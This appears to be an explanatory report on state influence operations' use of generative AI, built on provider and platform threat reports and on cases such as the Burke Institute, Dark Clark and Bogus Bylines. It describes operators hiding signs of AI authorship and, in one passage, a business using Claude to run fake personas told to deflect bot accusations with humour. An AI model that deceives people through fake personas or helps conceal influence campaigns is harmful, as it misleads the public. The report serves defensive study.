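# How fast state influence operators learn to use generative AI well

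## What are state influence operations, and what makes one sloppy?

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Hiding the source is the defining part, so a government that pays people to pose online as worried pensioners in Leipzig is running an influence operation, while a state broadcaster that praises the government under its own name is making propaganda. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) counts any effort to influence public debate or decision-making that relies "in part or in whole on covert activity", whether or not the material is false. The material is often true, as when a Russian network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy. For a state influence operation, the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank,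 also requires that a state actor coordinate or support the operation and that it serve that state's interests.

States have run influence operations for a very long time. Social media made them cheap, and since about 2023 operators have used generative AI to write, translate and illustrate their material. Much of it still contains visible mistakes, which researchers and companies use to catch some operations, so it matters how long operators will keep making them.

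The sponsor of an operation is the state body that orders or pays for it, and the operators are the people who carry it out day to day. Sponsors often use private contractors to run operations, and there can be several layers between sponsor and operator. A well-documented example is Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitates the websites of real news outlets and public bodies to weaken support for Ukraine. WQCS (2023), an American public radio station, listed fake sites for NATO, the German police and the French Foreign Ministry. Meta ties the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Meta also found that Doppelgänger and a newer ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor. The person who makes a mistake may therefore be several steps removed from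 the sponsor.

Two other long-running campaigns are Spamouflage and CopyCop. Spamouflage is a pro-Chinese network that mixes political posts with spam, probably as camouflage. The Star's *Meta says it disrupted two massive 'covert influence operations'* (2023) reports that Meta removed more than 7,700 of its Facebook accounts in one sweep. CopyCop, named by the security firm Recorded Future, is a network of fake local news sites built by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. An audit reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found 167 sites ahead of the 2024 US elections. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that data hacked from Dougan's devices confirms funding from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties. (Storm-1516 is a campaign that overlaps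 with CopyCop.) Dougan is plainly an operator, but it is harder to say whether the think tank is the sponsor or only passes on a sponsor's money, and this uncertainty about sponsors is typical.

Leaks like that are rare. Most public knowledge comes from threat reports, which are published accounts of discovered operations. Platforms such as Facebook and X publish them, and Meta has done so since 2017. Providers, the companies that offer AI models, also publish them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers influence operations and six other kinds of misuse. Governments do too, and VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, analysed 77 operations by Storm-1516 in a single report. Research groups such as Graphika and investigative newsrooms publish the rest.

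### Describing an operation

Most of these bodies use a vocabulary that Camille François proposed when she worked at Graphika. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separates who is running a campaign and with what intent (the actor), the techniques that let a few people look like many (the behaviour), and what the posts say or show (the content). The separation is useful because one part can be identified long before another. In one of her examples, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical leak in Louisiana in September 2014, with videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax, but platforms and the US government took years longer to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg.

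François points out that any user can see a post and form an opinion of it, while platforms see actors and behaviour far better than outsiders do. Meta has built its enforcement on this and removes networks for deceptive behaviour, whatever they post. AI providers have borrowed the layout. OpenAI's *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025), a case study of German-language posts from Russia, has sections headed Actor and Behavior. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* sets out a proposal to add distribution, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) published a version that adds degree and effect.

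Investigators usually measure an operation's degree, meaning how far it spread, with the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later investigated influence operations at Meta and OpenAI, designed it for comparing operations that are still running. The scale is based on where the operators planted their material and whether it "broke out", meaning that people outside the operation carried it to new communities.

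| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the community where operators planted it | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017: 15,000 tweets in minutes, silence within a couple of hours |
| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or presence on several platforms with no spread | Spamouflage, whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
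| Three | Spread on several platforms | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

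An operation's category can rise or fall over time. Nimmo puts the Internet Research Agency near the top in late 2016 and near the bottom by 2019. He also says that the scale approximates only *potential* impact. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms, which is enough for Category Six. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nobody outside the agency knows what the operators wanted, so the result may have pleased or disappointed them. Under the stricter standard in SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), only a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened anyway, counts as an effect.

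The scale also suits some operations better than others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a recent critique, gives the example of a business that Anthropic caught in 2025 using fake personas to build relationships inside communities and so promote its clients' political narratives. Operators who want the trust of a few hundred people have no reason to go viral, so a low category may only mean that they did not try to.

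### Five kinds of mistake, four kinds of observer

Detectable sloppiness means avoidable mistakes that let an observer recognise an operation as fake or AI-made. Sorting the mistakes by type is useful because some types will probably disappear faster than others.

*Tool leftovers* are things the AI tool produced that operators failed to remove, such as a prompt, a refusal message, a watermark or a file name. They are the crudest mistakes and the easiest to search for, since the same stock refusal can turn up on dozens of accounts. *AI-looking style* is subtler. It is wording or imagery that readers recognise as machine-made even when there are no leftovers. Readers are guessing, and sometimes a human wrote the text, but some operators still worry about it. Kabachynskyi's *Russia Runs ChatGPT-Powered Propaganda Farms to Target Africa* reports OpenAI's finding that operators had asked ChatGPT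 to remove long dashes.

*Language errors* are unidiomatic phrases or cultural slips that a native reader would notice. They are much older than generative AI. In early 2020 an Iranian operation wrote "U.S. navay", and Nimmo notes that the typo let researchers find each place where somebody had pasted the text unread. The German broadcaster DW describes awkward wording and botched transcriptions from Cyrillic on the sites of the pro-Russian Pravda network. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that OpenAI named one Russian group "Bad Grammar" for its sloppy writing.

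*Account-behaviour errors* are posting patterns, profiles or page details that show an account is not what it claims to be. Meta's 2026 cases include accounts that posted identical text in very short succession and a set of supposed Hungarian and Ukrainian news pages whose operators renamed them all at once just before a campaign. *Security lapses* expose the operators themselves. For example, an operator who asks ChatGPT to polish an internal report gives that report to OpenAI, which can read it and may publish what it finds.

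Observers notice different signs of sloppiness because they have access to different information. An ordinary reader sees one post at a time and can spot a leftover or an odd phrase if she knows the language well, but little more. Outside researchers also see only public material, but they can compare hundreds of accounts, look up domain registration dates, and search web archives. Platforms see logins, devices and payments. AI providers see what the operator asked for, and in what language, before the operator publishes anything. But they can't see what the operator does with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and use out of its maker's sight.

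### Good work, wide reach and staying hidden

The quality of an influence operation's content, its reach, and how easy the operation is to detect vary separately, though commentary on AI and influence operations tends to conflate them. Meta's report describes Doppelgänger as high in volume and low in quality, and says Meta's automated systems block the campaign's attempted ads, typically before anybody sees them. The report also describes an Iranian network with careful American personas, which connected only through US and Canadian IP addresses and had about 79,400 Instagram followers. That network had real reach and good security, but Meta's investigators still found it.

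Better content mostly helps an operation get past people who judge it by its content, namely readers and some researchers. Meta says that every covert network in its August 2026 report used generative AI in some form, and that it identified them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. Meta has an interest in saying that its defences work, and it can only count the networks it caught. Still, the claim makes sense, because well-written text does not hide the fact that accounts share a device. Detection also does not prove that an operation was sloppy, since an investigator with enough data can catch one that made no avoidable mistakes.

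### Who improved?

An influence operation can improve because its operators change how they work, which is operator learning, or because the AI models they use get better, which is tool improvement and requires no change in the operators' skill. One way to separate the two is to count as operator learning only the improvement that would have happened if the model had stayed the same.

Meta's cases include fairly clear examples of both. A network posing as local media in France and West Africa ran harmless patriotic ads to build an audience, then put political posts in its followers' feeds to avoid the rules on political advertising. This tactic did not require better AI models. By contrast, ANO Dialog's operators published AI-generated videos aimed at Armenians in which the invented people matched their invented profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort.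 Most of that improvement probably came from the companies that make image and video models.

Many cases depend on both what the operator knows and what the model can do. An operator who asks a chatbot to hide traces of their native language has to know that those traces could expose the operation, and the chatbot has to be able to remove them. The distinction matters for forecasts because a better model becomes available to careful and careless operators at the same time, while a lesson stays with the team that learned it and may be lost when its staff leave.

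### The International Burke Institute

A campaign that came to light in August 2026 illustrates nearly all of these terms. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv. Its main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index, which it says measures the real sovereignty of nearly 200 countries and which ranks the United States first and Russia fourth. On 25 August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the institute.

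OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. Their users wrote prompts in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. The sponsor is unknown. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* cites a Der Spiegel report that online evidence links the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. It also notes that nobody has conclusively shown that Moscow created and controlled the whole organisation. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute, but said it could not determine their relationship to the operators. Meta, which removed related accounts, called the institute a fabrication.

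The operators had ChatGPT write posts and comments, mostly in English, for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some appeared under the institute's name and logo, others from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. On Instagram, Meta found AI-generated personas of analysts and journalists, with matching profile photos and videos. The content on the site and elsewhere ranged from dry rankings to polemics against Emmanuel Macron.

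Its reach was small. Meta counted about 200 followers across the network's Facebook pages and about 200 across its Instagram accounts, after the network had spent about $6,400 on advertising, paid for in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. That may be a little low, because Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, found six weeks later that the index and several of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts, and Nimmo's criteria put pickup by mainstream media in Category Four.

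The operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, and OpenAI cites no language errors in the resulting posts. But an article about Germany on the institute's website referred to the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call their alliance of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours. *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and a German or English speaker would be unlikely to use it. OpenAI attributes the error to machine translation from a Slavic original and says its own models did not generate the site's articles. On Telegram, one operator had ChatGPT draw a logo for a channel called American Observer, but apparently nobody asked it to check the channel's profile, which promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

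OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. Copying gave the operators fluent academic English, but they mislabelled the articles. One on migration governance appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, noticed that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. These are account-behaviour errors in the broad sense, since the page details expose the operation to anyone who checks them.

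Any reader could have seen the site's mistakes, but hardly anybody had checked, and OpenAI believed that nobody had previously reported the campaign. The Wayback Machine, a web archive, shows nothing published on the site before October 2025 (though some of the articles OpenAI sampled have September dates), so the dead scholars and the food scientist may have been on display for as long as ten months. A security lapse exposed the campaign. OpenAI, the only observer who could read the prompts, started by investigating AI-generated social media posts, which led it to the website. One operator was also writing for a German-language Telegram channel, Lahme Ente, and another kept asking for Russian-language summaries of a dozen channels, which tied all of them together. OpenAI then passed what it knew to Meta, which used the information to find its part of the network.

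In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" Le Monde's report on OpenAI's findings. It says that it operates in Israel, publishes original research, and keeps an open-access library of works by scholars of sovereignty with full attribution. It adds that third parties may cite its work without that being evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". The library could explain some of the copying, but not the food scientist, and OpenAI's finding that the institute's own Substack account posted comments generated by the banned users weakens the argument about third parties. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, observes that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. Brandt used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence and now works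 at the Council on Foreign Relations. The institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

Brandt also writes that AI let the operators promote the institute without the language mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. That is right about the posts but wrong about the website and the Telegram profile. In this campaign, the AI-written part was cleaner than the part made without a chatbot, though OpenAI can confirm only whether its own models were used, and a translation program is an older kind of AI. If the pattern is common, a clumsy phrase is weak evidence that operators are bad at using AI, since it may come from a part of the operation where they did not use it. These operators had learned that Russian phrasing was dangerous, but they guarded against it only in the chatbot, where doing so took one line of instruction,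 and their use of the chatbot exposed them.

They, or whoever runs the site, could also learn from the exposure. Within two days of OpenAI's publication, somebody had replaced the food scientist's name on the migration article with the name of one of its real authors.

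## What have AI companies recorded about operators' use of their models?

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations on 30 May 2024, and by October 2026 it had exposed 30 such operations. Its reports help in judging how fast operators improve, because OpenAI can often compare the text an operator requested with the text that later appeared online. Where the two differ, somebody probably edited the text, and the edit shows what worried them. Other providers have published less, so the record mostly reflects OpenAI's view.

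### 2024: comments and a stray refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described campaigns that the company had shut down in the previous three months. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel* (2024) reports that they came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* reports that the five groups mostly used the models to write articles and social media posts, but also to make a few images and get some help debugging code. Several groups also wrote fake comments under their own posts to make them appear to have readers. All five used AI to some degree, but none relied on it alone.

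The best-known mistake in that group came from Bad Grammar, a Russian network that posted political comments on Telegram. One comment began "As an AI language model", a stock opening for ChatGPT's refusals at the time. The model had declined a request, and the network posted the refusal as a comment. The operators were also using ChatGPT to debug a bot that posted on Telegram, so perhaps nobody read the text first. None of the operations OpenAI has described in 2026 seems to have posted this kind of leftover model text. Either operators began to read what they posted or the models began to refuse in less recognisable words, and OpenAI's evidence does not show which.

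In October 2024 OpenAI first reported on Stop News, an operation it traced to Russia that would later reappear. Stop News published articles in English and French, mainly for readers in West Africa and Britain, through websites and accounts posing as news outlets. Many of the illustrations were bright, cartoon-like pictures made with OpenAI's own image generator, and they clearly looked AI-generated.

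### 2025: returning operators and several models at once

In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation, Sponsored Discontent, whose operators used ChatGPT to write long Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. Latin American news sites published them, in some cases as sponsored content. An editor, or at least whoever sold the advertising space, had to accept these articles, whereas Bad Grammar's comments from fake accounts only had to look plausible at a glance.

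OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered four new operations, which it named Sneer Review, High Five, Helgoland Bite and Uncle Spam, and the return of STORM-2035, an Iranian group whose accounts OpenAI had banned the previous August. Most of the activity was short posts and comments. Sneer Review, a Chinese operation, also had ChatGPT write an internal performance review, and its accounts' online behaviour closely matched the procedures in that review. Nearly every OpenAI report since has described similar documents from operators.

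In Anthropic's influence-for-hire case, from spring 2025, a business ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for several clients. It used Claude, Anthropic's model, not only to write the personas' comments but also to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas dealt with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. Their instructions told them to answer with humour if anybody accused them of being bots, so the operators had already considered that the comments might look AI-written. OpenAI linked the business to an actor it called A2Z, which it knew from its own models, so these operators had used at least two providers.

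OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that threat actors were increasingly spreading their work across providers. One example was Stop News, a returning operation whose operators asked ChatGPT for prompts that they apparently meant to give to other companies' video models. In a year, the operation had moved from cartoonish stills to video, mostly because usable video models had become widely available. The operators themselves chose to divide the work between providers, though they may simply have wanted the best tool for each step.

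Some of the operations in the October report had also begun asking ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which the model used so often that many readers took them for a sign of machine writing. OpenAI still judged overall that threat actors were fitting AI into their existing workflows "rather than building new workflows around AI".

Google and Microsoft describe similar uses in less detail. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that influence operators used its Gemini model for research, drafting and translation, and that none had gained a breakthrough capability from it. A year earlier, the group had found that Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of such use. In July 2025, Microsoft identified more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content, over twice as many as in July 2024. The count shows that operators used AI more often, but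 not whether they used it better.

### February 2026: hiding the machine

Two of the operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) paid attention to long dashes. The first, Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. OpenAI names no state sponsor, and part of the work went to a for-hire operator in Pakistan, so the operation may have been private. It is useful here because OpenAI could compare drafts with published copies. At least one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version except that the long dashes had been removed.

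The same operators were less careful with their Facebook pages. They created six on 14 and 15 October 2025, presenting them as Argentine news outlets. One, El Horizonte, listed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's public page information showed that its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The accounts also posted complaints about Rolling Stone Argentina's reporting on Rudnev under the magazine's unrelated posts about music.

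No Bell, the second operation, was probably Russian and wrote about African politics. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and avoid long dashes. One of the articles appeared on a Ghanaian news site with its long dashes missing, which garbled a sentence about a ceasefire. OpenAI does not establish who removed them. The website may have caused the error, since publishing software sometimes drops characters it cannot display, but the prompts clearly show that the user wanted to hide the use of AI.

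This user usually prompted in English but sometimes pasted Russian-language instructions that they attributed to a manager. These included edits and detailed feedback on the articles. Nobody seems to have given Bad Grammar similar feedback. The two cases involve different people, so they do not prove that anyone learned, but the manager's feedback is one of the few direct signs of quality control in the record.

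The manager does not seem to have worried much about the author's credibility. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD holder from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no other credible trace of him. Neither Norway's national research database nor the Bergen university library had any record of him, and the photograph used with his name online also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. An online report had already said that no such person exists. South Africa's *Sunday Independent* still printed his biography, though any editor could have made the same checks. Kenya Watchtower, a Kenyan page that carried the user's material, was originally called "Farmtown5", as its public history still showed. The operators had probably acquired the page from an outside supplier.

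OpenAI put both operations at the low end of Category Four because real news sites had published some of their articles. They did badly on social media, where No Bell's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers and typical posts by Trolling Stone drew fewer than ten reactions.

The third case, Fish Food, shows how little the text itself can matter. Its users supplied posts to Rybar, a large Russian network on Telegram and X, and to accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57, on an account with 827 followers. The same operator generated the tweets with the same model and prompt, so each account's audience is by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

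Fish Food's operators posted many of these texts word for word, which made them easy for OpenAI to match. Some of the accounts quoted one another on Telegram, and ChatGPT had generated both the quoted post and the one quoting it, though an ordinary reader would have had no reason to notice. The main user made a more serious mistake by asking ChatGPT to translate a list of the covert services that Rybar could sell and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

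### The anti-Takaichi hashtag

The same report may contain the best-documented case of an influence operation correcting a language error. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign along nearly the same lines, which was already under way, so the refusal had delayed the operation by two weeks at most.

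According to the status report, the campaign had launched several hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it in a small number of posts from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. In November a very similar hashtag appeared, with the same meaning but in more idiomatic Japanese. One YouTube channel posted the same video of Takaichi three times, on 27 October with the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes", on 6 November with the original hashtag, and on 18 November with the corrected one. OpenAI concludes that the same operators had probably updated their slogan.

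So the correction took about three weeks. Public ridicule probably did not prompt it, because hardly anyone had seen the hashtag. By 28 November none of the three videos had more than four views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108. Either somebody inside the operation must have noticed the problem or a better translation tool must have fixed it, but outsiders cannot tell which. OpenAI's models do not appear to have produced the posts, and the user's reports refer to Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, running on the operators' own machines.

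The correction didn't reach everyone. On 19 November, the day after the YouTube channel adopted the better phrase, an X account posted five tweets with the old one. The account's only earlier activity was a burst of nine replies in January 2025, most likely by the same operators, to a post by the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li. Reusing the account was also a mistake, because it let OpenAI connect the Takaichi campaign with the harassment of Chinese dissidents. One of the memes for Japanese readers had a Chinese title above a Japanese caption. On Pixiv, one account posted all five of its cartoons on a single day, and four of them were labelled as AI-made.

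The user's other reports led to similar finds. They claimed that operators had created Bluesky accounts impersonating leading dissidents, and OpenAI found five accounts impersonating a critic called Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. Many of these mistakes were public, but investigators knew where to look because of the status reports.

### June 2026: good advice and poor results

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first, Data Center Bandwagon, likely worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments, which would make them contractors. They posed as Americans and complained on X that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. The debate was real, and the posts linked to genuine news stories about power prices.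 One of the hashtags, #datacentersuccess, did not fit posts attacking data centres.

They also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which show a good understanding of how platforms catch people like them. One report, on Facebook, recommended creating believable personas with daily lives and building the accounts' identities through lifestyle posts and commentary. The accounts would interact with one another to spread a message while seeming organic. The report also recommended keeping backup accounts, separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination, and testing topics, formats and audiences and adjusting to the results. Almost all of these recommendations address mistakes in account behaviour that platforms have used to remove earlier networks.

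The posts that OpenAI could find were much less impressive. They were on X, most had little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. The team may have known what to do but not done it, perhaps because writing a plan is easier than running dozens of credible personas for a year. Or the Facebook accounts may have existed and been good enough to escape notice. The work reports are strong evidence of what the operators knew in 2026, but much weaker evidence of what they could do.

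Users in the second cluster, Tech and Tariffs, asked for short colloquial comments and for cartoons about American trade policy. They wanted the cartoons to show Trump and leave out Xi Jinping and any imagery of China, presumably because including Xi would have drawn attention to the cartoons' origin. They were less careful in describing themselves, and one told ChatGPT that the accounts were a "water army", the usual Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. Their language also resembled that of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

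Their X accounts led OpenAI to a wider group that was spreading false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI found that the accounts quoting one post all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers and only a few posts. X had apparently suspended them all without OpenAI's help. The first cluster's work report advised against using sparse profiles like these, but there is no evidence that the two teams shared advice.

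The Burke Institute campaign followed in August. Its operators wrote careful prompts but did sloppy work on its website. The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October did better than any of these earlier campaigns.

### October 2026: Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian one, Dark Clark, worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there and sometimes to interfere in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content.

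The reports described a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators ran it through an invented person called Mia Clark, under whose name they hired, paid and directed researchers in Latin America (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). OpenAI believes that the staff did not know they were working for Russians. It counted more than 60 articles, many of them original research, and called the centre "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted.

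This differs greatly from the Burke Institute, with its copied articles. Hiring people removed most of the errors that give fake institutions away, because real researchers had written the articles and could answer questions about them. This required no better model, only money, patience and someone who could manage staff remotely while pretending to be Mia Clark.

The operation's deceptions were more ordinary. ChatGPT wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz.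 The Bolivian government denied the claim.

An episode in Peru spread further. The operators claimed that in May they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Some schools supposedly complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The main evidence for the school events is the operators' own account, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with.

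OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale. Bot Mutiny and Lautman both report that this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The Polish politician's reaction fits Nimmo's criteria for that category. Johnson treats October's two ratings, a five and a four, as OpenAI's first high-impact cases, but only the five was a first, since Trolling Stone and No Bell had already reached the low end of Category Four in February.

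Fact-checkers and governments had rebutted some of the false claims, but *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's findings gave new information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A security lapse connected the campaigns. The operators gave ChatGPT their internal reports, including discussions of wage scales and of whom to hire and fire, so OpenAI could tell that they controlled the centre and were not merely observing it.

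They also asked ChatGPT about an organisation called Politology far more often than about any other Russian body. Politology grew out of the influence work of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. In its reports, Dark Clark claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether the two were the same organisation. Lautman cites a July investigation by the research group INPACT, which found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The investigation did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark. If the two organisations are the same, much of Dark Clark's skill comes from experience that its operators or their colleagues gained long before ChatGPT existed.

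### October 2026: Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, depended on ChatGPT much more directly. Its operators prompted mainly in Persian. They used the model to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write the emails that offered those articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but NPR identified two, the UK-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos pointed out that its staff do not review community posts before publication, so appearing there is little evidence of good writing, although the operators did have to persuade editors at other outlets.

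The invented journalists' articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, a span of about 15 months. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic". This is probably the clearest case in OpenAI's record of AI removing an obstacle that would have stopped an operation. Persian speakers who write English well enough for a foreign affairs magazine are expensive to hire, and ChatGPT let the operators manage with fewer of them or none.

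The same operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. It thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial influence-for-hire business but could not say which one. These operators, too, used ChatGPT to draft internal reports.

### AI added to older methods

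OpenAI's ratings for 2026 follow the route by which the material spread much more closely than the quality of the AI-generated text.

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Fake news pages and comments, with some articles on Argentine news sites | Low end of Four |
| No Bell | Articles on African news sites | Low end of Four |
| Fish Food | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings | Top end of Three |
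| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | One |
| Burke Institute | Its own website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Lower end of Three |
| Dark Clark | Forgeries that reached the press, and a front research centre | Five |
| Bogus Bylines (articles) | Articles offered to editors | Four |
| Bogus Bylines (comments) | Social media comments | Two |

OpenAI also concludes from its 30 cases that operations placing material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, which puts an article in a mainstream outlet in Category Four whether or not anybody reads it. One outlet that published Bogus Bylines articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Still, planting articles, forging letters and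 running front organisations are much older than chatbots. OpenAI says its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

Operators have become more careful in some respects than in others. Posted refusals disappear from OpenAI's reports after 2024, and by late 2025 several operators were trying to hide signs of AI in their writing. Invented experts, reused accounts and pages with revealing histories were still turning up in 2026, though neither October operation seems to have relied on anything as flimsy as Dr Godsin's degree. Security lapses hardly changed. Sneer Review exposed a performance review to OpenAI through ChatGPT in 2025, and in 2026 the Chinese teams, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines all exposed internal reports the same way. OpenAI is bound to find such cases, because operators who keep internal documents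 off ChatGPT are harder for it to catch. But it had been publishing what it found in users' prompts since May 2024, so these operators had plenty of warning. Dark Clark, the most accomplished of them, was nevertheless using ChatGPT mainly for its reports.

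## What do platforms and outside researchers find in the published material?

Investigators outside the AI companies mostly have only the published material to go on, and two groups that studied it have reached conclusions that look opposite. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine campaigns for Graphika and found that AI had brought more speed and volume but poor work. In Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a team that tracked thousands of accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 describes fewer posts and more careful behaviour. ("Slop" is the popular word for cheap, mass-produced AI content.)

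### Nine campaigns with visible flaws

In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would make influence campaigns larger, more persuasive and harder for investigators to spot. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy checked this prediction nearly three years later and concluded that the campaigns had grown but that fears about their sophistication were "largely overstated". The campaigns' flaws fall into four of the five kinds of mistake.

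| Campaign | What the analysts noticed | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger (Russian) | Crude ads and fake accounts promoting copies of real news sites | Account behaviour |
| CopyCop (Russian) | AI prompts left in articles and headlines; nearly identical headlines on supposedly separate sites | Tool leftovers; account behaviour |
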